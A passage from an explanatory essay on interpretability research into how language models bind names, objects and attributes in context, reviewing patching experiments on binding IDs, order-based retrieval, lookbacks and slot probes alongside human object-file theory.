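The mark does not seem to be the token's position in the text. These models represent position by rotating queries and keys at every layer by an angle that depends on where the token is, so changing the angle makes a vector appear to be somewhere else. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names past each other in small steps until they had traded places, and then did the same with the countries. If the model used position to bind names to countries, each swap should have reversed the answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small effect, since the model came to favor whichever country was placed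 later, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy. That seems fair, because a preference that is the same for both questions can't indicate which person lives in which country.

So the binding ID passes a test of position independence, even though the model assigns IDs in the order entities appear. Changing the positions afterward doesn't break the binding.

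Another, harder experiment added facts to the question, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and LLaMA-65b had to work out which color each person liked. It was right 73% to 79% of the time. Swapping the binding parts of either the names or the countries lowered this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to between 71% and 77%. The model could therefore reason from the altered pairs as well as look them up.

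The other experiment used sentences that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The experimenters held one of the three fixed, gave the model another and asked for the third. In all six arrangements, exchanging the binding parts reversed at least 97% of the answers. We would expect this if name, country and hobby all carry matching marks.

### Where binding IDs transfer and where they fail

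If the mark is independent of content, a mark from a text about food should also work in a text about countries. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the binding vectors in a text about three people and three countries, and the model's accuracy fell to chance. They then added differences estimated from other kinds of text.

| Source of the binding vectors | Accuracy |
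|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 87% |
| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colored shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

Guessing would give 33%. The second row comes from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so the mark does not depend on a name and its country being next to each other. Results were much worse for biographies, but there the attribute was a description, usually a sentence long, and the method changes activations at only one token of that description.

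The exchange also worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, and the smallest models showed little sign of binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that representations become more orderly as models grow. Size alone probably does not determine whether a model uses binding IDs, since more recent models with only 1.5 billion parameters show a related effect.

One task did not fit the account. The text listed the options of a multiple-choice question, with "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next, and the model then had to classify a film review by giving a letter. The experimenters made a second text with the letters swapped and copied activations from it into the first. If the activations at "Negative" encoded only the word's content and a mark for the first line, they would be equivalent in the two texts, and copying them would not change the answer. But copying the activations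 from the end of each option word and the space after it reversed nearly all the answers. The activations at the word seem to have included the letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding and which needs no index. They used Tulu-13b, which has had extra training in following instructions, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task, so the change of model may also have contributed to the different result.

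### Moving along the order of mention

The binding vectors work even though they are averages over texts with different names and countries, so they must encode something that all first pairs share, probably their order of mention.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied how models mark which object belongs to which box. They used 1,000 texts that each put seven objects in seven boxes and ended with a prompt such as "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activations at the box's letter in the prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along the main direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters.

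In one text, Box Z held the coffee, and the boxes after it held the stone, the map, the coat, the string, the watch and the meat. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation at "Z" one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". Two steps gave "map", and four, five and six gave "string", "watch" and "meat", as expected. Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat". This happens because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size sometimes falls short of the next range or skips one. On average, each object's score peaked at about the expected number of steps. The method also worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

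Order of mention usually correlates with distance from the start of the text, so Dai and colleagues separated the two. They put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The values along the direction still followed order and had almost no correlation with token position. In another test, they inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If a step along the direction meant moving a certain number of tokens, the model should have moved to one of the interjections, but it still moved to the next object.

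The ordering was almost as strong in texts that did not relate the objects to the boxes, such as one in which a bell and Box F are "scattered around". The direction therefore encodes order rather than which things belong together. This partly supports the comparison with object files, because it fits Pylyshyn's idea that a thing can have an index before it has any features attached. But when an object and a box have the same number, the model can't tell from the number alone that one is inside the other.

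Dai and colleagues looked only at the prompt, so their results do not show how the model assigns the numbers as it processes the text. In the prompt, "Z" is the last box mentioned, yet its activation places it first. The second "Z" has the same number as the first, as we would expect if both led to the same file, though the repeated letter makes this an easy case.

### One number for the thing and one for the relation

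When each box has only one fact, a single number is enough to mark which words belong together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines texts with several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. For each city, the researchers tried to predict from the activations in a middle layer whether it belonged to the first or second person and whether it was the first or second kind of fact. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a few directions in the activations were enough to predict both almost perfectly. Plotted on two of these directions, the cities formed a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the kind of fact.

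The grid also affected the answers. When the experimenters shifted the activation at "Berlin" across it, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest within the cell for Jose's current home and fell as the activation moved away. In another test, they showed the model Sean and his current city as an example and asked for the matching city for Jose. Changing only the relation number at the example lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the city under the next relation. This resembles the separate slots that Green and Quilty-Dunn propose for object files, because the experimenters could change which of Jose's facts the model reported without changing the person.

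However, the relation axis reflects some content. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, had similar positions in the grid. Directions that fitted texts about one subject often fitted texts about another poorly until Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. They calculated this shift separately for each cell, which guarantees some of the improvement in fit.

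### Whether the numbers count entities or facts

In the simplest texts, the second person is also the subject of the second fact, so the model could be counting either people or facts. Zhou (2026) separated these two possibilities in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Here Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact.

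Zhou measured how a model's activations at the end of a question change when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many texts. Adding the average change to the activations for a question about the first fact of a new list should make the model answer with the second. Across all possible switches in lists of four facts, adding such changes produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random changes almost never produced the intended answer.

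The texts with two subjects showed that the models tracked the order of facts rather than the order of names. In all three models, the activations for a question like the one about Carol were closer to those typical of a second fact than of a third name in at least 96% of cases. In Qwen, a change based on the order of facts produced the intended answer 65% of the time, while one based on the order of names never did.

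Object-file theory says Alice and Bob should have a file each, but in Zhou's experiment they share an address because they share a sentence. The address is more like a line number than an index for a person. In Dai and colleagues' grid, however, all the facts about Jose have the same person number, which suggests that the model does index people. Both studies may be right, because one examined the words of the text and the other examined the end of the question. A sharper test would mention a person again in a later sentence, as in "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. Alice owns a dog." Here "apple" and "dog" should have the same mark if the model numbers people, and different marks if it numbers facts.

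Zhou also found that a model learns to use order during training. After 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B's activations at the question depended on the name in the question, not on the fact's position in the list. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on the position instead of the name, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

### Is a binding ID an index?

The best argument for calling it an index is that a model uses it to work out which country goes with Alice, and it also works with names and countries that weren't used to estimate it. An index has to be assigned somehow, and assigning it by order need not make it a description, even though "the first pair" can be read as one. A cloakroom ticket, for example, shows when its owner arrived without describing the coat.

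The spacing of a model's marks affects how well they work, unlike ticket numbers, which an attendant could hand out in any order without causing more mistakes. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs very similar binding vectors, LLaMA-13b could no longer tell them apart, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Zhou found that the addresses of later facts lie closer together and that crowded addresses are harder to reach. The marks therefore keep some information about order, unlike a pure index.

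Models also do not rely on the mark alone. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that find the right box for an object. It found one component for order, which usually took up two or three dimensions, and another for the object's name, which took up nine or ten. Exchanging either component between two boxes moved some of the attention from one to the other, and exchanging both moved most of it. This supports the claim that the index is separate from the features, but it also shows that the model uses a feature to find the box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, where the name is especially useful.

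Another difference is that no single record holds everything about Alice, whereas each of Balaban and Luria's pointers leads to just one record. In LLaMA-30b, the mark is on Alice's name, the token after it and her country, and changing it at the country doesn't change it at the name. We could call all the tokens with the same mark a file, but its contents would be spread through the text and linked only by that mark.

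### Order in text and location in vision

In vision, location is the usual way to tell two similar objects apart. Words arrive one after another, so order could do the same for a text. People can use order in this way. Schneegans, McMaster and Bays (2022), in *Role of time in binding features in visual working memory*, showed participants three colored shapes, one after another in the same location. When participants were asked for the color and shape of the second item, for example, their mistakes about color were almost independent of their mistakes about shape. In another task, they saw a shape and reported its color and its position in the sequence. When they chose the wrong position, they usually also chose the color of the item that had been in that position. Participants seem to have connected color and shape only through the item's position in the sequence.

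Schneegans and colleagues treat this result as evidence against object files because they take the theory to mean that features, once joined, stay together without relying on time or place. A theory in which each feature is bound separately to an index is compatible with the result if order serves as the index. Binding IDs would fit that version well. In another experiment, five disks appeared at different times and in different places, and participants seemed to use both order and location, in proportions that varied from person to person.

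The comparison does not hold when things move. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* recounts that Pylyshyn introduced indexes to explain how people recognize that something they see now is the same thing they saw earlier. In *Working memory's pointer system is governed by physical objecthood, not spatiotemporal information*, Balaban (2026) had 15 people watch a moving shape for changes in its outline. They noticed changes just as well when the shape abruptly turned a corner at the same moment. In a second experiment with 30 people, the shape split because only half of it turned. People had the usual trouble noticing changes during a split, even in the half that kept going straight. The pointer seems to have followed the object rather than its path.

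Order of first mention, by contrast, never changes. The apple is still the first thing mentioned in the passage after it moves to Box C, so the move gives the model no reason to change its number. The sailor who is later called "the captain" would be a closer equivalent of a moving object, because the model would have to give the new phrase the sailor's old number.

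## How models retrieve what is bound to an entity

Even when "Alice" and "France" carry matching marks, the model still has to find the word with the right mark and copy something from it to answer a question. In object-file theory, a person who reaches Alice's file should have access to every feature in it. If models use records of that kind, questions about Alice's country and her job should lead to the same record, and where each fact appeared in the text should make little difference.

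### From a box to its object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, gets from a question to its answer. Each text described seven objects, each in its own box, and none of them moved. A text might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with the prompt "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these prompts correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects.

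The researchers started with the attention heads that directly affect the answer and worked backward to the heads that feed them. At each stage, they patched the connections between components and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They ended up with 72 heads, which do four jobs:

1. At the first "F", in the list, heads gather information from the rest of that clause.
2. At the second "F", in the prompt, heads pick up this information and extract the apple's place in the list.
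3. At the last token, heads copy this place over from the second "F".
4. Other heads at the last token use the place to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

When the researchers replaced the output of every head except these 72 with its average, the model still scored 66%. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it scored almost zero.

The heads that connect the prompt's "F" to the last token could have been passing on the box's letter, the object's name or the object's place. To test this, the researchers used two texts. In the first, a document was in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question was about Box X. In the second, a book, a cup and a computer were in Boxes A, B and C, and the question was about Box C. They then copied the output of the connecting heads from the second text into the first. Heads that pass on the object's name should make the model answer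 "computer", while heads that pass on its place should make it answer "cross", the third object in the first text. About 70% of the connecting heads encoded the place. Because the two texts had the same layout, this test can't separate order of mention from distance in tokens, but Dai and colleagues' experiments with filler phrases suggest that the heads encode order.

Using position makes sense here because "apple" comes before "Box F". The activations at "apple" therefore contain nothing about the box, so a head that searched for the letter F would not find it there.

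The model therefore uses information at the first "F" to find the word "apple", and gets the object from that word rather than from a list of contents stored at "Box F". The role of the heads at the first "F" is the least certain part of this account, because the researchers inferred it from which words those heads attend to.

The same heads do the same jobs in three versions of Llama-7B with extra training. One of them, Goat-7B, was trained further on arithmetic. It scored 82% on the box task, and the 72 heads alone scored 73%. Copying the output of Goat's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B raised Llama to Goat's level, which is not surprising because those heads output the answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the place also helped a good deal, and this is better evidence that Goat represents places more clearly than Llama does.

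### Pointers, addresses and beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more general form of this retrieval, which they call a lookback, in larger models. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "second character". One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds content the model may use later. The other, the pointer, goes to a token later in the text. When an attention head at the later token uses the pointer as its query, the address supplies the matching key, and the head retrieves the content.

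In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to output what Carla believes the cup contains, and to output "unknown" when a character couldn't know the answer.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers with two lookbacks. The word "coffee" has an address made up of two references, "second character" and "second object". In the first lookback, the model collects the same two references from "Carla" and "cup" at the last token of the question, uses them to locate "coffee", and retrieves a third reference, "second drink". In the second lookback, it uses "second drink" as a pointer back to "coffee" and copies the word.

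This account predicts that we can make the model give an answer that is wrong in both of two stories. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water, so the answer to the same question about Carla's cup is "tea". We can copy the activations at the last token of this question into the original run. If they already contain the word "tea", the model should output it. If they contain only the reference "first drink", the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the activations from any layer between 34 and 52 produced "beer", and copying them from layers after 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

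Another experiment supports the idea that there are two copies. The researchers gave the characters and objects each other's references. If the pointer and the address both come from these references, they should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. It mostly did. When the researchers froze the activations at the two drinks, so that only the pointer could change, the model named the other drink.

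The account also explains why a model answers "unknown". A question about what Bob believes the cup contains produces the pointer "first character, second object", and no drink in the story has that address. When the researchers changed only the character's reference in such a question, the answer switched from "unknown" to a drink.

The address at "coffee" identifies both Carla and the cup. In object-file theory, the cup's file would hold coffee among its features, and Carla would have a separate file. The model instead records one event, Carla filling the cup, at the last important word of the sentence, the only one that can draw on all the others. The model doesn't need a record of Carla's mind here either. She knows only about the drink she poured, so looking up who filled what gives the right belief.

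When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, his beliefs should cover more than his own actions, because he should now know about the coffee too. The researchers found signs of a third lookback, in which the sentence about observing holds an address and the question holds the pointer. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activations at either place alone had no effect, but changing both did, as we would expect if the pointer and address had to match. The researchers think this lookback fetches the reference for the observed character, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

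Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. With three characters, all three models could still answer when no character saw another, but none was reliable when some characters could observe others. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the lookbacks explain only its correct answers. On BigToM, a different set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct went through similar steps in similar layers but encoded the references in different directions of its activations, so the procedure seems to be more general than the encoding.

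### How a model learns to follow a chain

Transformers aren't designed with these lookups, so they must learn them in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed this in a small model with 37.8 million parameters. They trained it on 17-line programs that assign numbers to letters, or letters to other letters. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and then ask for w. The model has to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2, which programmers call dereferencing, while ignoring other chains.

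Accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favor numbers from the first two lines, which worked for 56% of programs because long chains tend to start early in the program. Between about steps 14,000 and 34,000, it began to learn a general method, which eventually raised its accuracy above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

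Patching showed how the general method works. In a program with the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", attention heads carry the 8 from the end of one line to the end of the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. Heads in the last layer then carry it to the answer. The activations hold the number and the letter in separate sets of directions. Swapping the activations along only one of these sets between programs changed the answer as predicted about 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as addressable memory, although the architecture reserves no space for this.

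The finished model kept the shortcut alongside the general method. When the answer was on the first line, the model sent that number straight to the end of the program, and it used the general method to override the shortcut when necessary. So even in a model with almost perfect accuracy, the route to a value can depend on where the value appears.

### Three routes to the same answer

Prakash and colleagues' stories about beliefs contain two or three characters, and with so few, a clause's place in the text is enough to find it. *Mixing Mechanisms* examines what happens in longer lists. The researchers call the items in one clause, such as a person and the food that person loves, an entity group. They tested up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms:

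- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. To find what Tim loves, it goes to the fourth group and takes the food.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. It looks for the food that goes with "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model picks up from the other item in the group.

The reflexive mechanism helps when a question asks for the word that came first. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", because "Tim" came earlier. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can search for the word with that pointer. But this search doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the answer is "Tim", and the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model can instead go to "tea" in the original sentence and follow the pointer stored there back to "Tim".

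In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts for which they lead to different answers. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second question into the first. The model's answer then depends on what those activations contain.

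| What the copied activations contain | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The place "second group" | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the activations might contain the word "pie" instead of a pointer to it. So the researchers changed the second text to say that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. If the activations had contained the answer, the model should have said "cod". It didn't, so the activations apparently contained a pointer that had no target in the first text. One layer later, the same procedure produced "cod", which shows that the model can name a food the first text doesn't mention once it has retrieved the word.

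The pattern was much the same across ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did at least one of the two main tasks, which were about objects in boxes and musicians at a festival. Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b did all ten tasks. Others were about laboratory experiments, sports events and entries in a Python program.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism had pointed to, becoming rarer with distance from it. If the copied position was the tenth, the model might name the food from the ninth or eleventh group.

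These neighbor errors come from an experiment in which the mechanisms point to different answers, so they don't mean that the model usually confuses neighbors when it reads a list of 20. When the positional mechanism and one of the others pointed to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. But the errors do show how the model answers without the other mechanisms. In a further test, where the copied name or pointer referred to something absent from the first text, the model relied on position alone and its answers again spread over the neighboring groups.

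In the middle of the list, models retrieve the last item in a group mainly through the lexical mechanism and the first item mainly through the reflexive mechanism. They use both for items in the middle of a group.

Blocking attention confirmed that the reflexive mechanism takes an extra step. When the answer came first in its group, the word in the question had to attend to its own earlier occurrence to pick up the pointer. Blocking this connection in a few early layers cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90% with the word in the question blocked from attending to any of the listed items in any layer. In that case, the word "Tim" in a question is enough to search for the food that goes with Tim.

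### A formula for the mixture

The researchers summarized these results in a formula that gives each group in the list a score:

> score of group *i* = *p* × N(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *l* × [*i* = *L*] + *r* × [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on *P*, with width σ. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of only one group. The weights *p*, *l* and *r* set the strength of each mechanism, and *l* and *r* can vary with the place of the group. The width also varies with place, as σ = α(*P*/*n*)² + β(*P*/*n*) + γ, where *n* is the number of groups and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Each group's probability is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of these values for all groups.

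In the experiment with Ann and Tim, the positional mechanism points to the second group, the lexical to the first and the reflexive to the third. To illustrate with invented weights, let *p* be 10, *l* be 2, *r* be 1 and σ be 1.

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 2.42 | 2 | 0 | 4.42 | 49% |
| jam | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 32% |
| pie | 2.42 | 0 | 1 | 3.42 | 18% |
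| tea | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 1% |

The curve is centered on "jam", but it is so wide that it gives "ale" more than half as many points as "jam", and the lexical mechanism then puts "ale" ahead. If we halve the width to 0.5 and change nothing else, the positional score of "jam" rises to 7.98 and its probability to 99%. The curve is roughly this narrow at the ends of a long list and twice as wide in the middle. If we don't intervene on the model, all three mechanisms point to "tea", which gets a probability of 99% even with the wide curve.

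To fit the real weights, the researchers ran 150 patching experiments for each of the 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R* in a list of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and used the rest to check and test it. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched Gemma-2-2b's probabilities on the music task, in which each group has three items. Scores range from 0, for distributions that do not overlap, to 1, for identical distributions.

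| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional one | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
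| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. *Mixing Mechanisms* sets out to correct the view that models retrieve by exact position. Predictions based on that view average 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly. That comparison understates how useful position is, because an exact position gets no credit for a near miss. A bell curve over positions scores between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other two mechanisms. Models therefore rely heavily on position, as the older view held, but represent it less precisely than that view assumed. In Qwen2.5-7b, an exact position scored 0.53 to 0.56 on the same task, about as well as an even spread.

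The formula describes averages over many lists, so it can't predict which neighbor a model will name in a particular text. It also doesn't explain why the curve widens. To investigate that, the researchers examined the activations. A probe could easily tell the first and last groups apart by position, but the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list grew.

### Crowded lists and filler text

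The middle of a longer list could blur because the list has more groups or because it has more words. To separate the two, the researchers added filler to shorter lists until they were as long as the list of 20. The filler changed the results little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of words.

To test the effect of filler, the researchers wrote 1,000 sentences that mention nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of them between neighboring groups. On the boxes task, Gemma-2-2b behaved much as before even when filler made the text ten times longer. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on place, although its information about place also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, that information had nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group,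 but was stronger in the second half.

The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long documents. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it with lists and filler, and real documents contain many other things that compete for attention. Using 12 different phrasings in the clauses, such as "was left in" and "ended up in", did not change the results.

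### How far the mixture depends on training

Models rely on place partly because of the texts they learned from. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on descriptions of up to eight colored shapes. For example, the model might read that there is a red circle and that the circle is item A, then have to name the red item. It mastered descriptions of this length but averaged only 37% on longer ones. Patching of the kind used in *Mixing Mechanisms* showed that its last layer retrieved almost entirely by place.

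Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, where no item comes first or second, and afterward on a mixture of pictures and text. Its average on long text descriptions rose to about 70%, and it now retrieved mainly by matching content. Pictures take up many tokens, but longer inputs don't seem to fully explain the gain, since spreading out the text descriptions with meaningless tokens, instead of training on pictures, raised the average to only 58%. The same change seems to happen in larger models. Qwen3-8B scored 63% on a set of text retrieval questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the version that also learned from images, scored 76%. On the easier question of which city a person lives in, the Qwen3-VL models got about 98% right even with 400 people in the text.

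Stronger models have mostly overcome the difficulty of finding a fact by its content, but some still had trouble with questions about position well into 2026. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists and asked for the item at a given position. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time. With lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found the right item 84% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but 16% when it was counted from the end. It always gave the right length for lists of up to 20 items, so counting was not the problem. These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could reason in writing first, its average score on questions about position rose from 63% to 94%. Evidently a model can use order to retrieve things without being able to answer questions about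 order, much as people can track a disk without being able to say which one it is.

### Does the model consult a file?

In these models, the different routes to an entity's properties don't end at a common record. In the music task, a question about Mary's instrument leads to the word "guitar", and a question about what Mary played on it leads to "pop". Each retrieval returns one word, and a question about another feature requires a new retrieval. A defender of the comparison with object files could argue that having several routes is not itself a problem, since people can recognize a friend by face, voice or name, but in that case there is still one record of the friend.

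The mechanism a model mainly uses also depends on word order. If "Mary" comes first in the clause and "guitar" last, the model finds the guitar mainly through the lexical mechanism and Mary mainly through the reflexive one. Object-file theory doesn't predict that people would need a different kind of search for the first feature they learned than for the last. Features in human object files may not all work alike either, since the one that singles out an object seems to have a special role. But that role depends on what makes the object stand out in a scene, whereas the difference in models arises because they process each word without access to later words.

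The lookback comes closer to the theory because its pointer leads to a place in the text without containing what is there, as an index should. The reflexive pointer is less like an index, although it leads directly to one word. In the experiment with Ann and Tim, it came from a text in which "pie" was in the second group, but it still led to "pie" in the third group of another text. It must therefore carry some information about the word "pie", whereas an index in Pylyshyn's sense does not describe what it points to.

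This matters most when two things share a description, the case indexes are meant to handle. *Mixing Mechanisms* used only lists with no repeated items. If two people called Ann appeared in the middle of a list of 20, the lexical mechanism would match both. If two people loved pie, a pointer to "pie" could lead to either one. Only the positional mechanism could keep the two people apart, and it is least precise in the middle of a long list.

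## Whether a model can hold two entities at one token

A person looking at a red square and a blue circle sees both at once and can answer a question about either. A transformer can often answer such questions without representing both objects at one token position. In "The square is red. The circle is blue", it can store the first fact at "red" and the second at "blue", and retrieve whichever one the question is about, so the model as a whole represents both objects.

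Some tasks, such as noticing that two neighboring characters have opposite traits, seem to require a model to bring information about both characters together somewhere. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for token positions that carry information about two characters, then tested what the model uses that information for.

### A probe that reads several characters

The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as athletic, honest or calm, without naming it. For instance, George collects smooth stones and breathes in rhythm with distant waves, so he is presumably calm. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

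An ordinary probe would predict one trait at each full stop. This one has to predict the trait of every character so far, so at a full stop in Bob's description it has to give Alice's trait as well as Bob's. It has several linear classifiers, which all the characters share, and a router for each character, which sets how much each classifier counts. Bogdan and Lindsey call the classifiers "slots". To predict the trait of character *e* from a vector **h**, the probe takes three steps:

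1. Each classifier *k* multiplies **h** by its own weights to get a score for each trait. Call this list of scores **z**(*k*).
2. The router for character *e* multiplies **h** by its own weights and turns the results into positive shares α(*e*, *k*) that sum to one.
3. The probe mixes the classifiers' scores in those shares and turns the mixture into probabilities:

> probabilities for character *e* = softmax(α(*e*, 1) × **z**(1) + α(*e*, 2) × **z**(2) + …)

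Softmax is the same conversion of scores into probabilities as in the formula for the three retrieval mechanisms, and the router uses it too.

As an invented example, take the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and a probe with two classifiers. From the vector at the end of Bob's sentence, the first classifier scores "tall" 0 and "cool" 4, while the second scores "tall" 4 and "cool" 0. Alice's router gives the first classifier a share of 10% and the second 90%. Her mixed scores are then 3.6 for "tall" and 0.4 for "cool", so the probe gives "tall" a probability of 96%. If Bob's router has the opposite shares, the probe gives "cool" a probability of 96% for Bob from the same vector.

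The researchers trained the classifiers and routers together on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. They did not assign classifiers to characters, so any specialization among the classifiers would have to come from the way the model encodes the traits.

### The current character and the one before

With four classifiers, one clearly specialized in the character the text was describing at that point, and another in the character described just before. These two read what Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity representations. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait it could still read late in the passage.

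The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so "the current character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" are nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations. One set of directions is also not a rotated copy of the other. A rotation would preserve the similarities between the directions for different traits, but those similarities had a correlation of only 0.34 across the two classifiers.

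The model needs different directions for the two people to avoid the binding problem. If it used the same directions for both when adding "tall" and "cool" to the vector at Bob's full stop, the vector would show that somebody was tall and somebody was cool, but not who was which.

The overall scores show how much of the readable information concerns these two characters. With eight characters, there are 36 ways to pair the character being described with one introduced so far. Eight of these pairs match the current character with itself, and seven match it with the previous one. A probe that was always right about the current character and otherwise guessed among 15 traits would score about 27%. If it was also always right about the previous character, it would score about 46%. The real probe scored 29.7% with one classifier and 47.0% with two. A probe with one classifier must give the same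 answer for every character, so its low score is weak evidence about the model. The score rose to 56.3% with four classifiers, partly because the probe could then read more about the first character, and to only 58.2% with seven.

Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 50.3% and 51.0% with four classifiers. The current-entity and prior-entity representations also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. In Qwen3-32B, a character's representation depended on where the character stood relative to the text the model was processing, and there was no fixed code for "a character the user described".

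The code for "previous character" shifts from one character to the next, whereas an index in object-file theory should stay with its object. When the text moves from Alice to Bob, the new tokens carry Alice's trait in this code. When it moves on to Carol, the new tokens carry Bob's trait in the code instead. Alice's own tokens still hold her trait in its original form, but the copy on later tokens identifies it only as the previous character's trait.

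These slots also differ from the memory slots of psychology, which each hold one object. Here a slot is a classifier that reads one kind of code, and every position in the text can have its own current and previous character. The researchers chose four slots because adding more improved accuracy little and four gave the most interpretable results, so four is not a limit on how many characters the model can store. The classifiers also don't correspond to the slots that Green and Quilty-Dunn propose within an object file, one for color and another for shape.

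### Four tests of what the model uses

To test whether the prior-entity representation affects answers, the researchers used shorter lists of six characters. One list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and continues with Carol, who is funny, David, who is brave, and Elaine, who is organized. Each of the four experiments had 200 trials, and the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that the next word would determine the answer.

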